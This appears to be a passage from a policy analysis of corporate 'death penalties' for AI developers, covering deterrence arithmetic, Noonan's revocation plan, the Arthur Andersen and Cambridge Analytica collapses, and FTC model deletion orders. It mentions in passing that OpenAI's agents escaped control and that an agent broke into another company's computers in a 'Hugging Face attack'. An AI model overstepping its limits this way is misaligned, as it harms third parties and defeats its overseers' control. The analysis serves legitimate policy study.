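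Severe penalties can also remove the reason to stop at a lesser offence. George Stigler made this point about marginal deterrence, the incentive to avoid the next, worse crime, in "The Optimum Enforcement of Laws" (1970, reprinted in Becker and Landes, *Essays in the economics of crime and punishment*, 1974). In his example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Likewise, if a law closed a developer for starting a forbidden training run, the owners would have nothing further to lose by finishing the run, releasing the model or hiding the evidence. A legislature can avoid this by reserving closure for the worst conduct and setting lighter penalties for the earlier steps.

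Fear of closure may also lower the chance of detection. The law professor Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that making companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from looking for those crimes, since whatever they find may be used against them. This is a serious problem for AI because the best evidence of what happened in a test is usually in the developer's own logs. Even Bonta's count of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents came from the company. If the developer in the example kept fewer records and stopped reporting incidents, causing p to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, the threat would cost its owners only $1 billion on average, even if detection always led to closure. A law could offset this by sparing companies that report incidents promptly and reserving closure for those that conceal them.

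Competition may keep the threat of closure from deterring a developer at all. Suppose the developer believes that whoever builds a certain system first will gain a lead worth $300 billion, and that skipping safety work would raise its own chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent. Skipping the work is then worth $30 billion to it, three times the $10 billion it would expect to lose even if closure were certain once it was caught. The penalty would deter managers even less if they expected the race to end before a court ruled, or the winner to be too important to shut down. To deter this developer, the authorities would need more than a 30 percent chance of catching it, or some way to reduce the value of winning. Restraining its rivals at the same time would help, because a company gains less by going on if it knows the others have also stopped.

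### Noonan's plan and the replies to it

Noonan thinks closure can work if a statute makes it credible. Congress would give federal courts the power to revoke state charters, and a third serious conviction within ten years would create a presumption in favour of revocation. Only crimes that caused real harm and that society regards as immoral would count, which excludes technical breaches. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its offences were at the mild end of the range. If its charter were revoked, no state could grant it a new one.

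The plan tries to stop the same leadership from rebuilding the firm. For five to ten years, the former directors could sit together on another company's board only as a minority, and key senior officers could not work together at all. Courts could enforce both rules by injunction. A court-appointed "czar" with industry experience would sell the business, in working units where possible. The proceeds would go first to costs, then to laid-off staff below management level, and finally to the shareholders. Noonan compares this to antitrust cases, in which courts have for decades ordered companies to sell off businesses.

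Ramirez had earlier argued that the state may need to "kill" a few corporations to deter the rest. Doing so would raise q, since each closure makes the next threat easier to believe.

Noonan's orderly sale should make judges more willing to order closure because it protects workers and customers, but it also raises the recovery share by returning money to shareholders. It could still strengthen deterrence overall. If the chance of closure rose from 20 to 60 percent while the owners recovered half their stake instead of nothing, their expected loss in the example would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. But if the czar found a buyer at 80 percent of the company's value, the expected loss at that same 60 percent chance would be $1.2 billion.

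The three-conviction rule is a bigger weakness. A developer that committed one offence a year for ten years, with a 10 percent chance of conviction each time, would have only about a 7 percent chance of reaching a third conviction. The offences would save its owners $20 billion, against an expected loss of about $7 billion. The threat becomes strong only after the second conviction, when the next offence puts the whole company at risk, but an AI developer's first serious offence could be its worst.

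BP, Noonan's own example, shows how slowly the rule would work. Of the cases Noonan describes from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Texas City explosion and the Alaskan spill led to criminal convictions, but the propane case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which is not a conviction. So even if a court had counted BP's subsidiaries together, closure would have been possible only after Deepwater Horizon. Noonan could fairly answer that by 2010 BP would have known it was one conviction away from closure, and might have run its rigs more carefully. But prosecutors could also have avoided the third conviction by settling, as they grew more inclined to do with large firms after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

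The limits on directors and senior officers would also miss most of the people who matter at an AI developer. Researchers and engineers could move to the buyer as a team, and Noonan would want them to, since the plan is meant to disturb employees as little as possible. The czar, like Ramirez's trustee, might then preserve what made the developer dangerous, here the team's knowledge.

### What studies of corporate deterrence have found

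Companies may not calculate as Becker's model assumes, so it matters whether penalties reduce offending in practice. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of four approaches: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and several measures at once. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures did so consistently, for both companies and individuals.

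An earlier and more detailed version of the review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, shows how small the effects were. It reports many of them as correlations, on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Measure against companies | Studies | Average correlation with less offending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
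| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures at once | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the confidence interval for combined measures excludes zero, and a correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. But eight other studies, which compared groups of companies, found a large reduction under regulatory policy, so the estimated effect depends heavily on how researchers measured it. Of the 25 averages Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence but only 4 were statistically significant.

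Weak research methods probably exaggerate even these effects. Studies of punitive sanctions tended to find more deterrence if they were older or did not control for other differences between companies. The results for combined measures rely on data from a single point in time, which cannot easily show whether enforcement reduced offending or was merely correlated with it. In its map of evidence on the rule of law, the research organisation 3ie rates its confidence in Simpson and colleagues as "high" but in Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low".

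In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rated these strategies "Ineffective" against corporate crime, based on the 2014 review. That rating goes too far, since Simpson and colleagues called the review's findings inconclusive and most of its averages rested on fewer than ten studies. The review also did not treat closure as a separate category. Its results concern everyday enforcement, and a penalty that ends a company might work differently.

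They still suggest that a government with the power to close developers should keep closure as a last resort. Simpson and colleagues connect their result for combined measures to the "enforcement pyramid" of the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate against firms that resist. If closure were the final step, a developer facing any lesser penalty would still have something to lose. Regular inspections at the lower levels would raise the chance of detection. In the formula, this deters exactly as much as a proportionate rise in the chance of closure, and it does far less damage to bystanders.

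A later handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), found some evidence that fines deter, but apparently only in the short term and only when they are very high. The chapter relies heavily on the same studies, so it adds little independent evidence, though its finding fits Becker's reasoning about penalties that companies seldom face.

The most recent review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), examined 33 long-running studies of company behaviour and found only "limited evidence favoring deterrence". A new law or a criminal sanction reduced reoffending in some studies, but sanctions made little difference in others. One study of American manufacturers gives slight support for restructuring because it linked a change of chief executive to fewer antitrust offences, although those changes were not penalties imposed by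 a state.

Kluin and colleagues also report that 11 percent of 567 Dutch companies handling hazardous chemicals accounted for about a third of the violations that inspectors detected between 2007 and 2021, which supports Noonan's focus on repeat offenders. Closing those companies at the start would have prevented at most that third of the violations, and fewer if the same plants had reopened under new owners.

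## Arthur Andersen: the closure of an audit firm in 2002

The prosecution of Arthur Andersen brought down a large, working company, and research on everyday enforcement can't show what happens in such a case. Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms that audited most large American companies. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States and 85,000 partners and staff worldwide. Prosecutors charged it with a crime in March 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

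### From Enron to the Supreme Court

Andersen audited Enron, an energy trader that had once been the seventh-largest company in America. Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts independently, but *Death of an Accountant* (Landsman, 2003) shows that Andersen had grown close to Enron. Enron paid Andersen more than $50 million in 2000 and had hired at least 125 of its accountants. Enron also complained about rulings by Andersen's experts on accounting standards, and in February 2001 Andersen took one of those experts, Carl Bass, off Enron work.

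Andersen was already in trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The firm had approved accounts in which another client, Waste Management, overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen paid a $7 million fine, and a court ordered it not to break the anti-fraud rules again.

On 16 October 2001 Enron reported a $618 million quarterly loss and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. That month Andersen's staff deleted many electronic files and destroyed what the Department of Justice's *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson on the Arthur Andersen Verdict* (2002) called "tons" of paper about Enron. They said they were following the firm's policy on which documents to keep. The SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. In January Andersen admitted the shredding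 and dismissed David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* summarises an account of the negotiations from a book by Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors. Prosecutors asked for a guilty plea, then offered a deferred prosecution agreement, which would not have required one. Andersen refused both and demanded that the government clear it. On 14 March prosecutors announced a single charge of obstruction of justice. They offered the agreement again, and Andersen refused. Companies usually settle at this point, so Andersen's managers may have thought they would win, or feared that any admission would help the investors who were suing over Enron.

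The trial began in May. After seven days of deliberation the jurors said they were deadlocked, and the judge told them to keep trying. They convicted Andersen three days later, on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005). The conviction was grounds for automatic suspension from practice before the SEC, as Andersen acknowledged in a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *Andersen admits end of audit practice* (2002). A suspended firm cannot audit public companies. On the day of the verdict, Andersen told the SEC (2002) that it would stop auditing them by 31 August, and it planned to surrender its state licences afterwards. In October the judge imposed the maximum fine, $500,000.

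The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and had not required them to connect the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The Court did not decide whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent, and the government could still retry the firm. But Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that only about 200 American employees were left, all working on the closure. Hasnas observes in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the ruling could not revive the firm.

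### What closed the firm

No court dissolved Andersen, and the fine was trivial for a firm with more than $9 billion in annual revenue. Clients closed it by leaving, most of them after the charge and many before the verdict. Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues (2008), in *Competition for Andersen's Clients*, counted the public companies that changed auditors each week:

| Period in 2002 | Public clients leaving Andersen |
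|---|---|
| January and February | Fewer than 20 in total |
| March, around the indictment | 20 to 40 a week |
| After the trial began on 7 May | More than 40 a week, with a peak of 80 |
| From 1 July | The last 100 or so, because of the conviction |

According to *Jurors convict Andersen firm of obstruction* (Hays, 2002), Andersen had lost more than a third of its public clients before the verdict.

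Buell says that clients had begun to abandon the firm before prosecutors charged it. The weekly counts only weakly support this, since Andersen still had about 2,400 public clients when it was indicted, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the GAO, Congress's investigative agency. But Kohlbeck and colleagues caution against inferring too much from the timing. Many clients were in the middle of their annual audits that winter, when changing auditors is very hard, so some that left in spring may have decided earlier because of Enron. Andersen was already losing serious business, and the indictment probably made the loss too large to survive, though nobody can know whether the firm would otherwise have lasted.

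Andersen also tried to sell itself. Deloitte, Ernst & Young and BDO Seidman each discussed buying its American audit business, and the talks with Deloitte were at their most serious around the time of the indictment. According to press reports, the firms feared they would inherit Andersen's liability for Enron. In April Andersen began selling the business in pieces.

Buell argues that Andersen collapsed so quickly because an audit firm sells its reputation for honesty. Clients pay for a signature that investors will trust, and the signature of a firm on trial for destroying evidence is worth little. Public companies also had a legal duty to keep their audits going, so they couldn't wait three years for the Supreme Court to rule.

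### Where the clients and staff went

Most of Andersen's public clients moved to its four largest competitors, the Big Four. GAO traced 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002 and found that 938 of them, or 87 percent, hired a Big Four firm. The other 147, mostly small companies, went to 52 smaller audit firms, and the Big Four ended up auditing about 98 percent of the total assets of all 1,085 companies.

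Many audit teams moved together. The Big Four bought 39 of the 65 American offices that had served public clients, which meant hiring the partners and staff and paying Andersen about $100,000 per partner to release them from non-compete agreements. The buyers kept 70 percent of the clients that were still with those offices at the time of sale. Ernst & Young won the largest share of clients from the offices that no large firm had bought, at 26 percent.

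Only 177 of the 674 clients that Kohlbeck and colleagues classified, about 26 percent, moved with their Andersen office to the firm that bought it. Most of the others had left before the sale or belonged to offices that none of the Big Four bought. The Houston office, in Enron's home city, was one of these, and it earned more in audit fees than any other office they classified. PricewaterhouseCoopers bought no offices, citing the legal risk and the difficulty of absorbing Andersen's culture.

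Other parts of the business moved to other firms as units. Deloitte bought most of the tax practice and KPMG bought the consulting practice. Robert Half, a staffing company, bought the internal audit and risk business and renamed it Protiviti. Andersen's offices abroad merged with various firms. Former partners started a tax firm, which took the Andersen name in 2014.

No one has traced all the employees, so it is impossible to calculate a recovery share for the whole firm. The profession kept most of Andersen's audit capacity, but the partners lost the wealth they had tied up in the firm.

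### The later work of Andersen's auditors

Dispersing a firm's staff would do little good if they repeated its mistakes elsewhere. The accounting professor Tim Seidel and colleagues compared recent audits by 199 Big Four partners who had worked at Andersen during its collapse with audits by 1,446 of their peers. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *BYU Study* (2022), clients of the former Andersen staff later corrected their accounts in 0.8 percent of cases, against 2.3 percent for the others. These clients were also less likely to report suspiciously small profits (12 percent against 14.8 percent), a possible sign that managers had hidden a loss. They paid 4.4 percent more in fees, which suggests that their auditors did more checking.

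Seidel thinks these auditors want to redeem themselves and know how badly a careless audit can end. But a reader commenting on *Study*, Going Concern's article about the research, suggested instead that only Andersen's best people got jobs at the Big Four and stayed. The sample can't rule this out because it excludes anyone who left the profession or joined a smaller firm. The audits took place 15 to 20 years after the collapse, so many of the 199 were probably junior staff in 2002 with little say in how Andersen treated Enron.

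It is also unclear whether Andersen's audits had been worse than its competitors'. *Comparing the Auditor Quality of Arthur Andersen* measured audit quality by legal actions against the five firms from 1996 to 2004. It found no difference in the first three years and lower quality at Andersen after that. But the later years include the aftermath of Enron, when plaintiffs had strong reason to look for faults in Andersen's work.

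Blouin, Grein and Rountree found that Andersen clients whose shareholders had more reason to distrust the managers were more likely to leave their old audit team, while those that would have found a change costly tended to follow the team to its new firm. If AI customers behaved the same way, those most worried about safety would avoid a closed developer's former staff, and those most dependent on its systems would follow them.

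### Whether the closure deterred others

Andersen never audited another public company, so the closure incapacitated it completely. The closure's effect on other audit firms is harder to measure because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same summer. The Act created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on keeping documents. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant at the SEC, told Greenhouse that the large firms had blocked reform "like a brick wall" and that only a catastrophe could overcome them. If Turner is right, Andersen's collapse may have improved auditing more by making the new law possible than by frightening the surviving firms.

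The closure also made it harder to threaten another audit firm with the same penalty. The Big Four audited companies accounting for 99 percent of all public companies' sales, and GAO doubted that smaller firms would grow enough to join them. Many large companies already had three or fewer possible auditors because of conflicts of interest and the need for industry expertise. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping wealthy clients evade taxes, prosecutors gave it a deferred prosecution agreement. The frontier AI industry is similarly small, and closing one developer could make the rest seem too important to close.

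### Markoff's study and the turn to settlements

After 2002, defence lawyers argued that charging any large company risked another collapse like Andersen's, with thousands of innocent people losing their jobs. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, this argument helped move prosecutors towards deferred prosecution agreements, which spared companies a conviction that might make them lose licences or government contracts.

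Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested whether convictions really close companies. Using a public database of convictions, he found 51 listed companies that federal courts had convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results:

- 36 were still in business, on the same stock exchange and under the same name.
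- 11 had merged with another company or been bought on favourable terms.
- 4 had failed, none of them because of the conviction.

Andersen was a partnership with no listed shares, so it isn't in the sample. The sample is also small. If convictions destroyed one listed company in twenty, a sample of 51 would still contain no such failure about 7 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that prosecutors chose whom to convict. If they gave agreements instead of convictions to the companies that looked most fragile, the convicted companies would have been more likely to survive anyway.

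Markoff partly allows for this. He would use deferred prosecution agreements only when a conviction would threaten a company's core business, and would prosecute other companies. He also found that many plea deals required the same compliance programmes that prosecutors sought through settlements, so prosecutors could often have obtained both the conviction and the reforms.

There is little evidence for Markoff's claim that the agreements have "spectacularly failed" to prevent repeat offending. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. That figure includes guilty pleas, so it cannot show whether deferred prosecution works less well than conviction. It also leaves out companies that reoffended without being caught.

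The threat behind a deferred prosecution agreement can be weak. Boeing signed one in January 2021 after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department had the charge dropped under a new settlement. An AI developer that expected similar treatment would have little reason to fear closure for breaking such an agreement.

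### How much misconduct goes undetected

Andersen's collapse also helped economists estimate the chance of detection, the least certain number in the deterrence condition. Its clients had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched the clients' accounts for fraud like Enron's. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared how often fraud came to light at these companies and at others.

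Suppose fraud is equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, and the extra scrutiny of the former clients exposes all of their fraud. If investigators then find fraud at 6 percent of the former clients and 2 percent of the other companies, the normal chance of detection is 2 divided by 6, or one in three.

The three economists applied this method to 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated the chance of detection at 29 to 52 percent, depending on the measure of fraud, and preferred a figure of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. They also estimated that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though most of the cases behind this figure are allegations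 that companies settled without a trial.

The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The economists found no sign of a difference between the two groups from 1998 to 2000, and the gap in detected fraud disappeared after 2003. If some fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is lower than they estimated.

Deterrence would be much easier with a one-in-three chance of being caught than with the one-in-ten chance assumed earlier for the $100 billion developer. To offset a $2 billion gain, courts would need to close only about 6 percent of the companies caught, if closure left the owners with nothing. Fining every company caught $6 billion would work equally well, and the developer could afford the fine, so Coffee's deterrence trap would not apply.

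But an AI developer's safety failures are probably harder to detect than accounting fraud. Large listed companies publish audited accounts, and short-sellers make money by finding faults in them. Few outsiders can examine a laboratory's internal tests, and according to California, OpenAI made public only about a third of its losses of control. The jump in fraud detection after 2001 suggests that bringing in new outside evaluators could expose many hidden problems without the state having to close the developer.

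### Was the closure justified?

Amlie and Mitschow (2004), in *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate*, applied the usual arguments about executing people to Andersen's case and concluded that its "death penalty" was justified. They note that some of the strongest objections are weaker here because a company isn't human. The government blamed the organisation as a whole, arguing that a business must itself answer when it "breeds a culture of deceit and contempt for the law" (Department of Justice, *Statement by Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson*, 2002). Andersen's record gives this view some support, since the firm was already under a court order when the shredding began and its senior managers had approved the removal of an expert whom Enron disliked. Buell adds that if prosecutors never accept the consequences of charging a company, the threat of prosecution loses its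 force.

*Rush to judgment* (Morrison, 2004) defends Andersen, arguing that politicians and journalists condemned the firm before they knew the facts. Morrison, a former Andersen accountant married to a retired partner, argues that Enron's managers committed the fraud inside partnerships that Andersen did not audit, and hid key documents from the firm. She says the shredded papers were duplicates, old magazines and similar clutter. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) also thought the prosecution's case was weak. Its *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* argues that the whole conviction depended on one in-house lawyer's edits to one memo.

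Morrison's point about the partnerships is relevant to the Enron fraud, but prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction. On that charge, Andersen's own statement to Congress counts against her. The firm told Congress that Duncan had directed "the purposeful destruction of a very substantial volume of documents" and appeared to be anticipating a government request for them. This is good evidence against Duncan, who pleaded guilty, but weaker evidence against the firm. Most of the 85,000 partners and staff had nothing to do with Enron, and the closure punished them even though the firm was never validly convicted.

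Prosecutors could have charged only the individuals responsible, though this would have left Andersen's management in place. The SEC could have imposed new managers or barred the firm from taking new clients, if Andersen had kept enough business to survive. Either course would have been easier to reverse when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. For an AI developer, a court could suspend dangerous work until an appeal ended, provided its order also kept the staff and models together.

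### Comparing Andersen with an AI developer

Much of an AI developer's value, like an audit firm's, lies in its skilled people. Andersen's competitors could rebuild a local practice by hiring its team, without taking on Andersen's debts. A rival AI company could likewise hire a closed developer's researchers. If Seidel's explanation is right, the rival might get safer work from them, but it would also gain their ability to build dangerous models.

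Little of Andersen's capacity to audit remained once its partners and clients had gone, because it had no equivalent of model weights or a data centre. An AI developer's trained models would still work if its staff left, so a state that wanted to end the developer's capability would have to deal with the models separately from the people.

Reputation also matters less to an AI developer, because many customers can judge for themselves whether a model is useful. An indictment might frighten hospitals, banks or government departments, but it would probably not drive away most chatbot users. Buell notes that BP and Siemens survived criminal convictions, and an AI developer's customers would probably behave more like theirs than like Andersen's. But if the law required developers of advanced AI to hold a licence that they lost on conviction, a criminal verdict could close a developer even if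 its customers wanted to stay.

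## Cambridge Analytica, and orders to delete models

Cambridge Analytica, a British and American political consultancy, also collapsed without a court penalty. It closed in May 2018 after a scandal over Facebook data, and ten weeks later some of its former staff launched a similar firm. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued a model deletion order in the case.

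### Profiling voters from Facebook data

Several companies shared the Cambridge Analytica brand. The British ones were part of a group called SCL, and the American one belonged mainly to the family of Robert Mercer, a hedge fund manager who supported conservative causes. Alexander Nix ran the business as chief executive. It worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race.

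In 2014 SCL hired Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, to predict Americans' personalities from their Facebook profiles. Phillips describes how this worked in the FTC's *Opinion of the Commission*. The firm paid Facebook users a few dollars to take a survey. Half of them at first refused to let Kogan's app see their profiles, so the firm added a promise not to download their names or anything else that identified them. The app collected their Facebook IDs anyway. Facebook still let older apps read the profiles of a user's friends, so the app also collected data on 50 to 65 million friends of about 260,000 participants. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' answers and the pages they had "liked", then used it to score the friends' personalities. He and the firm matched the scores to voter records so that campaigns could aim advertising at particular voters.

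Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reviewed 700 terabytes of material from the investigation. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that SCL had mostly used free, widely available software. SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and some of its staff doubted them. Nix told a court that the firm had dropped Kogan's models in late 2015 because Facebook's own targeting tools worked better.

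### How the firm closed

After the Guardian exposed the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the firm delete the data. SCL's staff searched their servers for it in early 2016 and deleted more in April 2017, around the time Nix certified in writing that all of it was gone. The ICO found that staff were later unsure how well the deletion had worked. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former contractor, told journalists that some of the data remained.

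Facebook suspended the firm on 16 March. Three days later the broadcaster Channel 4 showed secretly filmed footage of Nix talking about entrapping politicians, and on 23 March the ICO searched the firm's offices. On 2 May the firm announced that it was "immediately ceasing all operations" and had filed for insolvency, according to DW's *Cambridge Analytica shuts down* (2018). The six British companies went into compulsory liquidation in April 2019, The Shift News reported. Compulsory liquidation is a procedure for companies that can't pay their debts, and no court imposed it here as a punishment.

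The firm's investors blamed Nix's filmed remarks and sued him, but they lost. Nix said of the day Facebook cut the firm off, "The business died on that day". Moulder (2024), in *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*, found that Facebook's suspension of the firm had left it largely unable to provide its services, and that publicity about the data had probably driven its clients away. Barclays then gave notice that it would close the British companies' accounts.

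As with Andersen, customers and suppliers acted long before any court could. A cloud provider could likewise cut off an AI developer that rents its computers, and would not need to prove anything to a judge first. A developer with its own data centres would be harder to shut down this way.

About 110 employees faced redundancy. Some clients who had paid in advance also demanded refunds, including one that wanted $200,000 back.

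### What reappeared

Many journalists expected the firm to return as Emerdata, a British company with some of the same directors. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Could Be Reborn Under a Different Name* (2018) found the directors' names in public filings and suggested that they might resume operations. The Benton Institute's press summary, *Cambridge Analytica Closes, Rebranded as Emerdata*, presents the rebranding as fact in its title, but its text describes it only as a possibility that executives had raised privately.

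According to the court record, executives set up Emerdata in August 2017 to raise money and bring the British and American companies under one owner. Emerdata bought them in January 2018, two months before the scandal broke, so it was their parent company, not a successor. It later told the court that it had wasted $19 million on the purchase and owned nothing except the failed companies. The judge also upheld Nix's claims against it, worth about $12 million. The owners therefore recovered close to nothing.

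The suspicion of a planned comeback had some basis. On 21 April 2018, eleven days before the closure, Nix wrote to Emerdata's shareholders proposing two new businesses. He offered $1 million to seed Firecrest, a company registered the month before, though he accepted that his reputation might keep him from a role there. He would also set up an offshore company to continue the political work outside the United States, with a team from Cambridge Analytica and perhaps its brand. He said he already had a first contract worth about $2 million.

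SCL's co-founder, Nigel Oakes, denied that anyone would revive the firm. In BloombergQuint's *Cambridge Analytica Won't Be Revived Under New Company Name* (2018), he said that Firecrest would be wound down and "nobody is working together". He seems to have been right about Firecrest, and there is no sign that Nix's offshore company ever opened, but some of the staff were soon working together elsewhere.

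Auspex International is the clearest successor to Cambridge Analytica. According to City A.M.'s *Meet Auspex International*, its founders registered it on 7 June 2018, and its only backer was Ahmad Al-Khatib, who had been a director of Emerdata until May. Research Live's *Former Cambridge Analytica director opens new political consultancy* reports that Mark Turnbull, who had run Cambridge Analytica's international political work, became managing director. Seven other members of his old team joined him, and Auspex already had a contract in an African country, according to a Financial Times report summarised by PYMNTS. The eight were only about 7 percent of the old firm's staff, but they had worked together before and had a backer and a client.

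The Associated Press reported in June 2018 that at least four former Cambridge Analytica employees were connected with Data Propria, a firm run by Matt Oczkowski, who had been Cambridge Analytica's head of product. Oczkowski confirmed that Data Propria would work for the Republican National Committee on that year's midterm elections, but denied the AP's report that it was also working on Trump's 2020 campaign.

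None of this shows that either firm used the Facebook data. If the ICO was right about the software, they had little need for that data, because a few experienced people with clients could start again using free tools and data that anyone could buy. Wylie had also left with know-how before any penalty seemed likely. He quit in 2014 and took confidential material to start a competitor, Eunoia Technologies.

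SCL's rapid collapse may have prevented it from regrouping in a more harmful way. The ICO found that SCL had been planning to move its data offshore to escape scrutiny but stopped trading before it could. The company closed less than seven weeks after Facebook suspended it. A slow court case would give an AI developer far longer to move its model weights, which are also easier to move than a large, badly organised collection of databases.

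### Nix's disqualification as a director

When the firm closed, the ICO promised to pursue individuals and monitor any successor companies, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica closes but ICO investigation rolls on*. It referred Nix's conduct to the Insolvency Service, the British agency that investigates failed companies. Nix accepted a seven-year ban on being a director, which began on 5 October 2020. The ban also prevents him from taking part in forming, promoting or managing a company without a court's permission, according to National Technology News' *Former Cambridge Analytica boss gets 7-year disqualification*.

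The ban was over how Nix had sold the firm's services, not over the Facebook data. He did not dispute that he had let SCL's companies offer potentially unethical services to prospective clients.

The ban makes it harder for Nix to carry out the plan in his letter, but it came 29 months after the closure, when Auspex and Data Propria were already in business. He can also still take an ordinary job or advise clients. Breaking a ban is a crime, but some people do it. The Insolvency Service's *Maximum 15-year ban for fake insolvency practitioner* describes a man who ran a company while disqualified and then received a second ban of fifteen years, the maximum.

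At an AI developer, such a ban would not cover the researchers, and neither would Noonan's limits on senior officers. But the ban could deter executives better than closure does, because it still applies to them at their next company.

### The 2019 order to destroy algorithms

The FTC's *Final Order* was aimed at what the firm had made from the data. Once the order took effect, Cambridge Analytica had to:

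1. give the FTC a sworn list, within ten days, of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it;
2. destroy the data within the same ten days, along with any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from it;
3. swear within 30 days that it had done so;
4. let the FTC copy its records and inspect its computers.

The order also banned the firm from ever benefiting from the data. It binds the company's successors for at least twenty years, and its main prohibitions cover employees and anyone else working with the company who knows about the order.

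By then the American company was bankrupt and had not answered the FTC's complaint, so almost nobody was left to obey the order. Phillips acknowledged that other people and organisations still had the data or models based on it. The ICO had found data in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that Kogan or his company had shared some with Eunoia and two universities. The FTC obtained separate agreements from Nix and Kogan to destroy what they held. The ICO required the people it contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies, the same kind of certificate Facebook had relied on in 2017.

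The most reliable deletion was on equipment the ICO had seized, because its own staff made sure the data and models were gone before returning it. A state that wanted to destroy an AI developer's models would also do better to take control of the computers first.

### Later orders, and the FTC's retreat

In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo-storage app Ever. Everalbum had combined customers' photos with public ones to develop facial recognition software for businesses, and had kept photos from people who closed their accounts. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* highlighted the requirement to delete the resulting models as well as the photos. The order covered anything developed even partly from customers' faces, so it applied to the models even though they had also been developed from public photos.

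But the company, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already replaced the model in September 2020, before the FTC ordered it to destroy the old one, with a model that used none of Ever's customer data.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged the app had collected children's data without parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

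The 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the closest to AI safety. Its facial recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers, especially women and people of colour, as likely shoplifters. The FTC objected mainly that Rite Aid had used the system without reasonable safeguards. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, tell its suppliers to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security for five years. It had already switched the system off in 2020, so the five-year bar probably restrained it more than the deletion did.

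The other orders depended on how companies had obtained or kept their data, so they would be a poor precedent against OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. An agent can break into another company's computers even if its developer had a right to the training data. Rite Aid's case suggests the FTC might justify deletion on the grounds that a company lacked safeguards, but no court has yet tested that argument on a frontier model.

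The FTC now seems less willing to use the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Mark Meador, a commissioner, called deletion one of the "more extreme measures" in March 2026, and that the FTC's settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. On 5 June 2026, the FTC approved a final order against Illuminate Education, an education software company, after a data breach (Alston & Bird). The FTC describes the order as requiring the company to delete unnecessary data, and does not mention models.

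In 2014, OkCupid gave photos and other user data to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The FTC can't fine a company for this kind of violation, so its settlement, which didn't require deletion, took nothing from OkCupid. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted 3 million photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. It had kept the photos for up to twelve years, long enough for any benefit to have spread into later products.

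### Finding every copy and descendant

A court that ordered a developer to delete a frontier model would first need a list of the files. Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep others on backup systems and customer-facing servers. Inspectors could check these places with the developer's help, but they could not rule out a copy on an undisclosed drive. The order would therefore still depend partly on sworn statements and the threat of prosecution for lying.

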